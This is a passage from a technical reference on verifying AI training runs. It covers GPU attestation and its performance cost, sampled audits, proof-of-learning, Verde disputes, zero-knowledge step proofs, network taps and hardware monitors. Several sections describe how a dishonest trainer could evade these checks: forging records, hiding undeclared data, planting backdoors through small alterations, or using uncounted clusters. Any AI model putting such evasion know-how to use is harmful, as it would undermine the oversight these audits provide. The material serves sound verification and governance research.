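| Hopper, Protected PCIe | All 8 in a server | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. The newest generation, Rubin, extends the protected area to a whole rack, which Nvidia calls a first. Nvidia also plans a "bare metal" version without a virtual machine. According to Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, customers who use the bare metal version have to build and secure the whole software stack themselves, including the operating system. An auditor would probably have more software to examine as a result.

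An administrator changes an H100's mode by writing a control bit to a small memory that keeps its contents without power. According to an article in ACM Queue, this can be done by software on the machine or through a separate management channel. The change takes effect only after a reset, which scrubs the GPU's memory and resets its registers and on-chip stores. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that the reset also destroys the encryption keys. The control bit survives the reset, so the GPU stays in the chosen mode until someone changes it.

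The machine's owner controls these modes. The commands in Lenovo Press's setup guide for its servers require full administrator rights on the host. In clusters managed by Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to machines, the administrator sets a label on each server to "on", "off" or "ppcie", according to Nvidia's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*. A second label shows the mode last applied. Both labels are ordinary text on the owner's system, so an outsider cannot use them as proof of the mode.

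Switching modes requires a reset, which wipes the GPU's memory, so a trainer can't switch between two training steps without saving the model and loading it again. A trainer therefore chooses attested mode for a whole job, or at least a long stretch of one.

### From nonce to key release

When the virtual machine starts, the GPU's driver and its firmware (the low-level software on the chip) agree on a secret session key and use it to encrypt their messages. The verifier can then question the GPU. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the exchange, which runs roughly as follows:

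1. The verifier generates a nonce, and the driver passes it to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns a report with measurements of its firmware and configuration, and signs it.
3. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificate and follows the chain of signatures back to Nvidia.
4. It asks an online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
5. It checks the report's signature against the GPU's certificate, and the nonce against the one it sent.
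6. It compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for that driver and firmware.

The signature in step 2 depends on a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacturing. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* says that software, firmware and the host never have access to the key. In step 4, the service answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes a second nonce for this answer, so that nobody can reuse an old "good" after Nvidia has revoked a certificate.

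The reference values in step 6 are public. A wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, shows that Nvidia lists them by version, such as driver 535.104.05 on Hopper. The list also covers network cards and the switches between GPUs.

The GPU's report doesn't identify the program that the customer loaded, so the verifier also needs a report from the CPU, which contains a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. Intel offers a service that checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia's service, and returns one signed result covering both. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns nothing. Nvidia also supplies a verifier that runs locally, which doesn't need the online checking service but still relies on Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

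Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a company can use attestation to let others run its model without revealing the weights. The weights arrive encrypted, and a key broker releases the decryption key only if the machine passes attestation.

A trainer that already has its own weights and data doesn't need a key from anyone, so a failed attestation would stop its training only if an agreement or law required it to stop.

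#### How the mode appears

According to Nvidia's release notes for Hopper, a GPU started in the developer setting is clearly identified and fails attestation. A GPU that passes was therefore not started in that setting. For Protected PCIe, attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches between them.

An attestation report is stronger evidence than the fact that a GPU is running. In the on setting, the driver accepts no work until a "GPU-ready" bit is 1. The attestation software normally sets this bit after the GPU passes the check, but according to the release notes, users can also set it by hand, so a trainer could skip the check and start computing.

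Nvidia is extending attestation beyond confidential computing, according to the abstract of a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). As GPUs and other devices begin to sign reports in more modes, an auditor will have to check which mode a report describes, because a valid signature alone won't show that confidential computing's protections were on.

#### Thousands of reports

A job on 10,000 GPUs, with eight in each virtual machine, would produce 10,000 GPU reports and 1,250 CPU reports. The auditor would have to match these reports to one another and to the job. Rubin may reduce this work, because Nvidia aims to attest the GPUs, CPUs and switches of a rack as one system. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes similar reports from network cards, which could help show which machines were connected.

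False failures are also a problem at this scale. The Trusted Computing Group points out that large training machines have almost no spare parts and that one bad attestation result can wrongly mark expensive hardware as unfit for use. If one check in 10,000 failed by mistake, a job that checked 10,000 GPUs at startup would have at least one false failure in 63% of starts.

### Where the time goes

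Attested mode barely slows arithmetic, but it loses time encrypting the commands and data that travel between chips. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a blog post from a confidential computing company, reports that matrix products on a B300 ran at 99.8% of normal speed. A paired matrix engine, by contrast, doubles the arithmetic and leaves the data transfers mostly unchanged.

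The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in low figures, but they also report some high ones. They ran each job with the mode on and off on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs and Intel CPUs:

| Operation | Mode off | Mode on |
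|---|---|---|
| Starting one kernel | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs |
| Small message between GPUs | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs |
| Sum across four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s |

The paper puts the loss in the last row at about 10%, but its own figures give 16%.

The first row matters most for programs that start many small kernels. In one test, a program that started about 181 kernels per step took 2.64 milliseconds with the mode off and 6.36 with it on. When the researchers recorded the whole step as a single graph, which the CPU submits with one command, the times were 2.50 and 2.59 milliseconds. The extra 12 microseconds per kernel would explain only 2.2 of the 3.7 milliseconds that the mode added without the graph. Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds a minimum, and they measured about 31 per kernel with eight GPUs.

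Data moving between a CPU and a GPU must pass through a shared staging area because the GPU can't access the protected memory directly. The sender encrypts the data and places it there, and the receiver decrypts it. On the B200 server, large transfers peaked at about 10 gigabytes a second. One CPU core does the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads didn't help. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a faster method in which the GPU joins the protected area and exchanges data with it directly, but it needs a compatible CPU and supporting software.

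#### Running a trained model

On one GPU, the speed lost to attested mode depends mainly on the software. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on one B200 with 16 to 64 requests at a time. With unmodified software, turning on attested mode cut throughput by 34% to 39%. The GPU normally starts on the next token while the last one is being copied to the CPU, but in attested mode it had to wait for the copy to finish. Moving the copy to a separate thread restored the normal time per token. With this and other changes, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost at most 0.6% with 1 to 32 requests, though one combination of long inputs and outputs lost 6.5%.

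*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a less favourable case, in which one H100 had to keep swapping models in and out of memory. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher with the mode off, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. Most training jobs keep their model on the GPUs, so they would rarely slow down this much.

For larger systems, Nvidia claims up to 98% of normal performance. It tested a B300 system running Qwen3.5-397B, a 397-billion-parameter model, with 4 to 256 requests at a time. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%, and only two of the 14 settings reached 98% of normal.

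Asad and Grunseid's figures for eight B200s are similar. They served MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, to 32 users at a time. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was about 3% for answers of 2,048 tokens and rose to 14% for answers of 256. The GPUs exchange much more data while processing the prompt, whose tokens all go through the network together, than while generating the answer one token at a time. A training step also processes many tokens together, so 14% is probably the better guide to training.

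#### Training on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid's training results fit that expectation. The mixture-of-experts model in the table sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. Asad and Grunseid don't give the batch sizes.

| Model | Time per step, mode off | Time per step, mode on | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
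| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

With a 13% slowdown, a 54-day training run would take 61 days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown for repeatable mode, 1.6% to 8.2% on eight H100s, but their models and GPUs differed from those used for the 13% figure.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. Each exchange takes 19% longer because bandwidth drops from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second. To slow a step by 13%, exchanges would have to take up about 70% of it, which is a lot but perhaps possible for a model whose every layer is split eight ways. The 24% slowdown is harder to explain, because even a step made up entirely of exchanges would take only 19% longer. They suggest that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the step and so increases the share spent on exchanges, but in their test the 8-bit step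 was longer than the 16-bit one even with the mode off. Slower small messages or kernel starts probably contribute too.

Combining attested and repeatable modes might slow training by more than the two separate slowdowns added together. Confidential computing blocks a feature that lets the switch send one GPU's data to several others at once. The repeatable Llama runs had near-zero communication overhead because the switch added up the numbers, and this may depend on the blocked feature. If so, the trainer would need a slower way to get repeatable sums.

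#### Training across servers

Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of servers, and these measurements cover only one. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential computing on Blackwell blocks this, so data for another server has to go through the CPU and the slow encrypted path on each server.

To estimate roughly how much that could matter, suppose many servers each hold a copy of the 41-billion-parameter model and combine their 16-bit gradients after every step. Each GPU holds an eighth of the gradients, about 10 gigabytes, and common methods require it to send and receive about twice that amount. At 10 gigabytes a second, this adds at least 2 seconds to a step of about 16 seconds. A trainer could reduce the delay by combining gradients less often or by running part of the transfer during computation. The direct method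 between GPU and CPU could also help if network cards supported it, as could Rubin's rack-sized protected area.

### What a report proves

The table applies to a pair of valid reports, one from the GPU and one from the CPU:

| Trainer's claim | Do the reports support it? |
|---|---|
| This is a genuine Nvidia GPU of the stated model | Yes |
| It was running this firmware with the protections on | Yes, when it signed |
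| The virtual machine started with this software | Yes |
| This training program ran | Only if the measured software includes it |
| It used this dataset | No |
| The arithmetic was correct | No |
| No other chips took part | No |

The fourth row depends on how the trainer packages the program. An undeclared learning rate changes the hash only if the measured software contains that setting, not if the program reads it from a file on another disk. The auditor would have to require the measured software either to include every setting or to hash each file it loads and report the hashes.

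Attestation typically happens once, at startup, so the measured software also has to prevent anyone from logging in later and starting a second program. A flaw in the training program could let someone run other code too, without changing the startup hash. Nvidia lists application vulnerabilities among the things its protection doesn't cover.

However, the GPU can't leave the mode and return without losing its connection to the software in the virtual machine, because each change needs a reset, which destroys the session keys. If that software is part of the measured set, it can record the break and require a new report. This would partly substitute for a trustworthy switch counter.

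The measured program could hash each batch of data as it reads it. The auditor would then know which bytes went into the run, but not whether they match the trainer's description.

Encryption detects errors introduced in transit, but not errors in the computation itself. Each encrypted message carries a tag calculated from its contents and the key, so if a bit flips on the way from the CPU to the GPU, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. But if a faulty matrix unit outputs 58 instead of 50, the GPU encrypts 58 and attaches a valid tag, so the receiver accepts the wrong value.

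All of the "yes" answers assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key or otherwise broken into the hardware. Researchers have published physical attacks that weaken some confidential-computing systems, and Nvidia says "sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope. That exclusion is serious for an auditor because the trainer may have the machines in its own building for years.

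## Committing to a training run and auditing samples of it

Instead of relying on a key inside the chip, an auditor can use a record of the training run as evidence. The trainer commits to the record and later has to show that randomly chosen parts of it are correct. The order of events is usually:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and the procedure.
2. During training, it commits to intermediate results, such as the weights after each step.
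3. Once the trainer can no longer change the record, the auditor sends an unpredictable challenge.
4. The trainer opens the chosen parts, and the auditor reruns them or checks a proof that they are correct.

### Why the order matters

Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and the trainer uses undeclared data in 1,000 of them. The auditor reruns 1,000 steps chosen at random. Each choice has a 99% chance of landing on a step without undeclared data, so the chance of missing every step that used it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the trainer knew the auditor's choices in advance, it could run those steps honestly and cheat in others without being caught.

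The first commitment has to come before the run for a similar reason. A trainer that commits to its data only afterward can look for an innocent dataset that seems to lead to the finished weights. Committing beforehand would force it to choose a false dataset without yet knowing the weights that dataset has to lead to.

The trainer also needs protection from an auditor who claims to choose at random but doesn't. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the auditor pick a random seed before training and publish a commitment to it. When the record is complete, the auditor signs its last hash and then reveals the seed, which determines which steps are audited. The commitment hides the seed from the trainer until then and prevents the auditor from changing it after seeing the record.

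If the trainer can't open a chosen part, it fails the audit. If another part could be chosen instead, a trainer could hide its dishonest steps by claiming to have lost the files for them.

### Proof-of-learning and monitored chips

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early version of this for settling who owns a model and for checking work done by hired machines. The trainer saves the model's weights every k steps and records the order of the training data. A verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result with the next saved set. It accepts a close match because repeating the same steps can give different weights even in an honest run. To save work, the verifier checks only the largest updates, on the theory that forged records contain bigger jumps than real ones.

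Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that someone with only the finished weights could forge a record that passed verification. This was possible because the tolerance allowed discrepancies to go undetected and the forger could influence which updates the verifier checked. They named commitments as a promising remedy. Repeatable mode would also help by removing the need for a tolerance, and choosing steps at random after the commitment would stop a forger from influencing which ones are checked.

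Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to laws and treaties on AI training. The problem is harder here because the suspect is the trainer, which knows the true history of the run. A government might also be willing to spend more on disguising that history than on the training itself.

In Shavit's design, firmware on each chip pauses the work at random moments, hashes the part of the model's weights in that chip's memory, and stores the hash where the trainer can't change it. The timing is random because a trainer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The trainer keeps a full record of its data, settings and checkpoints, and later has to show that the record leads to the hashed weights. The reruns that check this take place on an isolated cluster that the trainer and the verifier both trust, so that the data stays secret.

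Inspectors also examine a random sample of chips to read the hashes and look for tampering. Suppose a trainer owns 100,000 H100s, and a forbidden run would occupy about 3,800 of them for 30 days. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the 3,800 will take at least one during the run. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and inspecting 63 chips a month has a 90% chance of finding one that does. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot taken before the run passed the limit isn't evidence of a violation.

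A trainer could cheat by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed, which the auditor can check. The firmware could also log a hash of the data and settings at the start, so that the trainer can't later make up a history to match a snapshot. It is unclear how to hash the data at the start in online reinforcement learning, where the model's own actions produce the training data.

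Shavit left open the central problem of finding a check on training records that is both efficient and provably hard to fool. The design also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If an auditor's rerun disagrees with the trainer's record, a third party has to decide who is right, preferably without repeating the whole run. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor repeats the training and builds a Merkle tree of its checkpoints, as the trainer did. If the two roots differ, the trainer and auditor compare branches of the trees, halving the range each time, until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. The third party then needs to examine only the interval before that checkpoint. The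 search also protects the trainer, because an auditor who alleges misconduct has to show where it happened.

In Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, a client gives the same job to two trainers. If the trainers disagree, Verde narrows the dispute to a single operation, and a referee with little computing power settles it.

#### Finding the step

The trainers first send the referee hashes of a few widely spaced checkpoints. They then rerun only the interval where their hashes first differ, this time with checkpoints closer together. For a run of 8,000 steps with 20 intervals per round, the search might go like this:

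```
round 1   20 intervals of 400 steps   first difference in steps 2,801 to 3,200
round 2   20 intervals of 20 steps    first difference in steps 2,941 to 2,960
round 3   20 single steps             first difference at step 2,947
```

Each trainer reruns 400 steps and then 20, or about 5% of the original work. With 100 intervals per round, the share falls to about 1%, but the first set of checkpoints grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

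#### Finding the operation

Both trainers then list every operation in the disputed step in a fixed order. Each entry records the operation and its settings, the source of its inputs, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The root hash of this list is also the checkpoint hash from the first phase, so neither trainer can change its account between phases.

The referee looks for the first entry that differs. What it does next depends on the difference:

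| What differs | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operation or its settings | Compares both with the client's specification |
| An input | Traces it to the starting weights, the data or an earlier operation on which the trainers agree |
| An output | Recalculates that one operation |

In the earlier example, the weight is 1.0, the gradient is 0.5 and the declared learning rate is 0.1. Trainer A gets 0.95, while trainer B secretly uses a learning rate of 0.2 and gets 0.90. If B lists its learning rate as 0.2, the referee sees that the rate doesn't match the specification. If B lists it as 0.1, the referee calculates 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 instead of B's 0.90 and rules against B. Arun and colleagues estimate that recalculating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

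The procedure identifies who gave a wrong result but not why, so an honest trainer whose GPU silently corrupted a value would lose the dispute just as a dishonest one would.

Verde also needs at least one honest trainer. If both cheat in different ways, the referee will reject one wrong result and accept the other. If they agree on the same wrong result, there is no dispute for the referee to settle. Running everything twice at least doubles the computation, and for the largest models the second trainer would need an equally large cluster and the data. An auditor could reduce the computation by rerunning only sampled segments and using Verde's search when a segment doesn't match the trainer's result.

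### Proving sampled steps without revealing them

Verde's referee knows the model's design and has access to the training data, which companies and governments may refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about its private inputs. In their June 2026 preprint, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe how a trainer could use such proofs for sampled parts of a large training run. They haven't built the full system, so most of the figures below are their estimates.

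#### Before training

The trainer writes down one complete training step, from the model's layers to the settings for repeatable mode. It keeps this specification secret and publishes one hash:

```
H( H(specification), root of dataset, root of starting weights )
```

The auditor then picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one complete step on them and proves that the examples belong to the dataset and that the step followed the specification. This first-step proof (a "genesis proof" in the preprint) shows that the trainer has a working program that matches the hash. The trainer can't prepare the step in advance because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will pick. The proof doesn't cover later steps.

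#### During training

At every step, the GPUs hash six tables of numbers in each layer: its input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the result of attention. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, these tables total about 35 gigabytes per step. The trainer publishes the roots in a chain where each link includes the hash of the previous one, so it can't replace an earlier root unnoticed.

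To challenge a step, the auditor names a table and some random entries in it. The trainer loads the weights it saved for that step, reruns the calculation on its own GPUs, and feeds the resulting numbers into a public proof program. The program checks that the numbers match the published roots and recalculates each chosen entry. It then produces a step proof of about 200 kilobytes, which the auditor can check in milliseconds on a laptop.

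Freivalds' check would take much less computation than recalculating entries, but it can't be used here because it introduces rounding differences and the proof has to match the GPU's result exactly.

#### The network tap

Because the trainer supplies all the hashes described so far, it could invent a consistent record for a run that never took place. The auditor therefore needs an independent record. In this design, it comes from a network tap, a device that the auditor owns and installs on the cables between servers. The tap copies and hashes the passing data without altering it.

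In repeatable mode, the inputs to a step determine which bytes cross the network. If the trainer's record gives one entry of a layer's output as 0.73, and the next layer is on another server, the same 0.73 must appear at the right place in the message the tap captured. The tap also counts the exchanges between servers, which reveals any extra training steps.

A second version uses network cards that sign a statement identifying the firmware they run. Existing clusters could adopt it sooner, but it offers weaker protection against a trainer that can tamper with the firmware or the supply chain.

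#### Running limits on compute

Before training, the trainer can also commit to limits, such as a maximum number of arithmetic operations. Each step proof then includes a running total:

```
total(t) = total(t − 1) + operations in step t
total(t) ≤ declared limit
```

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, and regulators currently rely on those developers to report the total. If each step takes 10²⁰ operations and the limit is 10²⁵, the trainer can't produce a valid proof for step 100,001. Only sampled steps receive proofs, but if the model's size is fixed, the auditor can also calculate the total by multiplying the operations per step by the number of steps.

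To exceed the limit secretly, the trainer would have to understate the size of the model, the amount of data or the number of steps. A wider model would have more weights than the declared one, so its Merkle tree would have the wrong shape. If the trainer used twice the declared data, half the steps would contain undeclared examples, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding one. Extra steps would show up in the tap's count.

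These checks cover only the cluster with the taps. A trainer could still use a second cluster elsewhere, which is why Shavit's proposal includes an international register of chip owners.

### What the proofs would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the training overhead at about 2% to 10%. They base this on a $100 million run of a model with 405 billion parameters:

| Part of the system | Share of training cost |
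|---|---|
| Repeatable mode | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% |
| Proofs of sampled steps | About 0.33% |

The first row comes from a much smaller model on eight GPUs. The second assumes a faster hashing routine than the current one, which adds 1.6% to 3.3%. With the current routine, the total could reach about 12%.

The storage figure is low because it covers so few steps. The weights for one step take up 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps need 81 terabytes. If the auditor revealed the random seed only after 100,000 steps, the trainer would have to store 81 petabytes of weights or recreate them from older checkpoints. Alternatively, the parties could divide the run into short windows, and the auditor could reveal a separate seed at the end of each one. The trainer could delete the old weights once it had answered that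 window's challenges.

The 0.33% figure for proofs depends on how many complete steps the auditor checks. It covers 10,000 small challenges, 600 medium ones and only ten complete steps. Proving one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. That is 14 times the cost of running the step, which is about $1,000 if a $100 million run has 100,000 steps. Proving 1,000 complete steps would cost $14 million, more than all the other parts combined. An auditor interested only in the compute limit would need far fewer proofs, which the researchers estimate would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

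#### The 500,000-fold estimate

Other researchers are much more pessimistic. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000-fold. Arun and colleagues write that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as running the program.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the high estimate for existing methods but dispute that it applies to zero-knowledge proofs in general. Existing systems convert the model to exact arithmetic and prove every operation. The new design proves the GPU's actual rounded arithmetic, but most of the reduction in overhead comes from checking fewer operations. A proof that covered every matrix entry in one step would involve about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ elementary equations, compared with 2.6 × 10¹³ for the sampled version. The low overhead therefore depends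 on accepting some chance that the audit misses something a full proof would catch.

The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, and custom verification chips in six to ten years. The 36-month estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems, at least one of which may have no solution.

### How much a sample can miss

For most of the matrix products it checks, the design samples 4,605 random entries. If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − f)⁴⁶⁰⁵. For a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384, which has about 33.6 million entries, this gives:

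| Share of entries that are wrong | Number of wrong entries | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 335,500 | All but about 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 33,550 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 3,355 | 37% |
| One in a million | 34 | 0.5% |

The first row is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The auditor can catch smaller deviations by taking more samples, but catching one wrong entry in a million with 99% probability would take about 4.6 million samples.

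Many kinds of cheating change far more than 1% of the entries. An undeclared learning rate affects nearly every weight update, and a different dataset affects nearly every number in the forward pass. Small deviations also don't help a trainer exceed a compute limit, because that requires a larger model, more data or more steps.

Small alterations matter when the trainer wants to influence what the model learns, for example to plant a backdoor. A few altered numbers early in a step can affect everything calculated from them. The later operations would still pass the audit because they process the altered numbers correctly. To catch the alteration, the auditor has to sample the place where it happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how small an alteration could be and still be useful to a cheating trainer.

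The same problem applies to whole steps. If the auditor samples 1,000 steps out of 100,000, it has only a 1% chance of checking any particular step. Such an audit is likely to catch sustained cheating but miss a single targeted change.

#### Honest trainers with faulty chips

In this design, a single random fault can make an honest trainer fail an audit even if the auditor never samples the wrong number. Suppose a GPU stored 58 instead of 50 during training, and the trainer hashed the table containing the 58. When the trainer reruns the step after a challenge, a healthy GPU gives 50, so the new Merkle root doesn't match the published one. Unless the trainer kept the original table, it can't open even the correct entries.

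How often this happens depends on the fault rate. The preprint assumes one fault per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, or 100 to 1,000 faults in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. At the rate ByteDance measured, the same run would have about five incidents. If each fault affected one step and the auditor sampled 1% of steps, five faults would give an honest trainer about a 5% chance of failing at least one challenge, and 100 faults would give a 63% chance. The researchers list telling such faults from deliberate changes as an unsolved problem.

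### Parts that nobody has built

The greatest risk is the proof of the backward pass (backpropagation). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this step for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Their first target is a model with only one million parameters, and they say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

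Earlier systems come close in some respects. zkDL proves training steps for image models with tens of millions of parameters, but in exact arithmetic. VeriLoRA proves steps for a model with 13 billion parameters, taking about 250 seconds per step, but only for a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

Another limitation of the network tap is that it captures traffic between servers but not between the GPUs inside one server. Large models often split each layer across those GPUs, so the tap can't confirm the partial results they exchange. The researchers suggest that trusted hardware in the GPUs could hash this traffic, but Nvidia's confidential computing currently lacks the necessary interface and is too slow.

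Even the visible traffic is hard to interpret. When servers add up gradients, they send partial sums over the cables that may not appear in the trainer's record. The position of each number in the traffic also depends on the settings of Nvidia's communication library, which has no stable public format for its messages. Someone would have to modify the library, add a layer that translates its messages, or persuade Nvidia to support a documented format.

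The design also excludes the training of mixture-of-experts models, a common type that includes some of the largest recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In these models, the data determines which subnetworks process each token, so the specification can't list every calculation in advance. Verifying their training would also require the trainer to commit to those routing choices and prove that they were correct.

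In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so the trainer can't commit to the data before the run. The trainer could instead commit to the random seeds used to generate the answers, and the auditor could check that the committed weights and seeds produce the recorded text. The auditor also needs to check how the answers were scored. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with maths and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score an answer. If a trained model does the scoring, the auditor would also have to verify that model's training.

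## Whether switchable hardware could supply the evidence

In the audits described so far, the trainer produces most of the record itself. Network taps and zero-knowledge proofs could check parts of it, but both still have gaps. A chip that signed a record of its own calculations could fill those gaps, provided the auditor trusted the chip.

### What each mode would add

Switching modes saves time only if the machine can run fast for most steps and slow down for a few. Comparison mode allows this, because some matrix engines can change mode between tasks. The other modes don't, because repeatable mode has to cover every step and switching Nvidia's attested mode on or off requires a reset.

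Comparison mode is also the least useful to an auditor. Repeatable mode lets a rerun expose an undeclared program or dataset, and attested mode can show which chip did the rerun and what software it started with. Comparison mode catches only random faults, and rerunning a step in that mode comes too late to help an honest trainer that has already committed to a corrupted value. To avoid this, the trainer would have to run every step in comparison mode, which takes nearly twice as long.

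Comparison mode could still make the rerun more reliable, because a GPU with a persistent defect might otherwise repeat its original error and produce a matching result. But the auditor could get much the same protection without special hardware by requiring the rerun to use a different GPU of the same model.

A switchable engine also has to produce the same bits in both modes, or reruns would fail even when the original work was honest. RedMulE-FT, the engine with paired rows of multipliers, should meet this condition because each row adds in the same way in either mode, and comparison mode changes only which results the row works on.

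### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol combines the modes. It is a construction of this reference, and nobody has built or tested it.

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a job hash, which fixes the program, its settings, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. After each step, the trainer commits to an input root, which covers the weights, examples and random-number state at the start of the step, and an output root, which covers the new weights.
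3. The auditor then draws a random number and sends it to the trainer. If the number is divisible by 100, the trainer reruns the step in verified mode.
4. During the rerun, the chip hashes the program it loads and the data it reads and writes, and signs a record.
5. The auditor compares the record with the trainer's commitment.

The record contains:

```
record     = (chip identity, mode, job hash, step number,
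              input root, output root, counter, random number)
signature  = Sign(chip key, record)
```

The signature, random number, counter and job hash are there to meet the four requirements for a trustworthy record of the mode.

In the earlier example, the trainer declares a learning rate of 0.1 but uses 0.2, so a weight becomes 0.90 instead of 0.95. If the auditor selects that step and the trainer reruns the declared program, the chip calculates 0.95 and signs an output root that doesn't match the commitment. If the trainer reruns the undeclared program instead, the output matches but the job hash doesn't. A missing record counts as a failure, as in other audits.

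The counter adds up the chip's matrix operations in every mode. Suppose each step takes 10¹⁵ operations on one chip, and the auditor selects step 2,900 and then step 3,010. Between the two records, the chip should have performed 110 steps and one rerun, or 111 × 10¹⁵ operations. If the counter rose by 611 × 10¹⁵, the chip also did undeclared work equivalent to 500 steps.

The trainer must not be able to reset this counter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends secure memory that keeps its contents without power and that only one designated component can read or write. One way to build it might be to put ordinary flash memory in a protected enclosure and filter its power supply, so an attacker can't cause errors with sudden voltage changes.

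The auditor never receives the weights or the data and doesn't need a cluster for reruns. The trainer can also delete the old weights as soon as it learns that a step wasn't selected. In exchange, the auditor has to trust the chip's key and the circuits that fill in the record.

#### Cost and chance of detection

A selected step costs twice as much as usual, once for the original and once for the rerun. If the auditor selects 1% of steps and the trainer falsifies 300, then:

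```
cost of the run       0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01
chance of detection   1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.951
```

The overhead is about 1%, and the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one false step. If the rerun also uses comparison mode at half speed, the selected step costs three times as much and the overhead is 2%. For other sampling rates, without comparison mode, the figures are:

| Steps selected | Extra time | Chance of catching 300 false steps | False steps needed for a 95% chance |
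|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 10% | 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |

The protocol therefore suits rules that a trainer can break only over many steps, such as a limit on computing.

These figures assume that the trainer can't predict the selection, even one step ahead, and that the auditor has counted all the relevant chips. If the real training ran on a second, uncounted cluster, the chance of detection would be zero.

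The 1% covers only the reruns. The trainer also needs repeatable mode for the whole run, which added 1.6% to 8.2% in the Llama test. With today's GPUs, the trainer would need attested mode too, which added 13% in one test of 16-bit training on eight GPUs. Simply adding the three figures gives about 16% to 22%, and today's GPUs would still not produce the full record.

The amount of evidence is also large. In a run of 100,000 steps on 10,000 chips, the auditor would select about 1,000 steps, and every chip would sign a record for each, making 10 million records. The auditor would have to check that the data each chip received matched what its neighbours sent.

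### A separate processor that watches the accelerator

Current accelerators can't sign such a record. The best-developed proposal, known as flexHEG, would leave the accelerator's own circuits mostly unchanged. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each accelerator in an enclosure with a small open-source processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could read, encrypt or block them.

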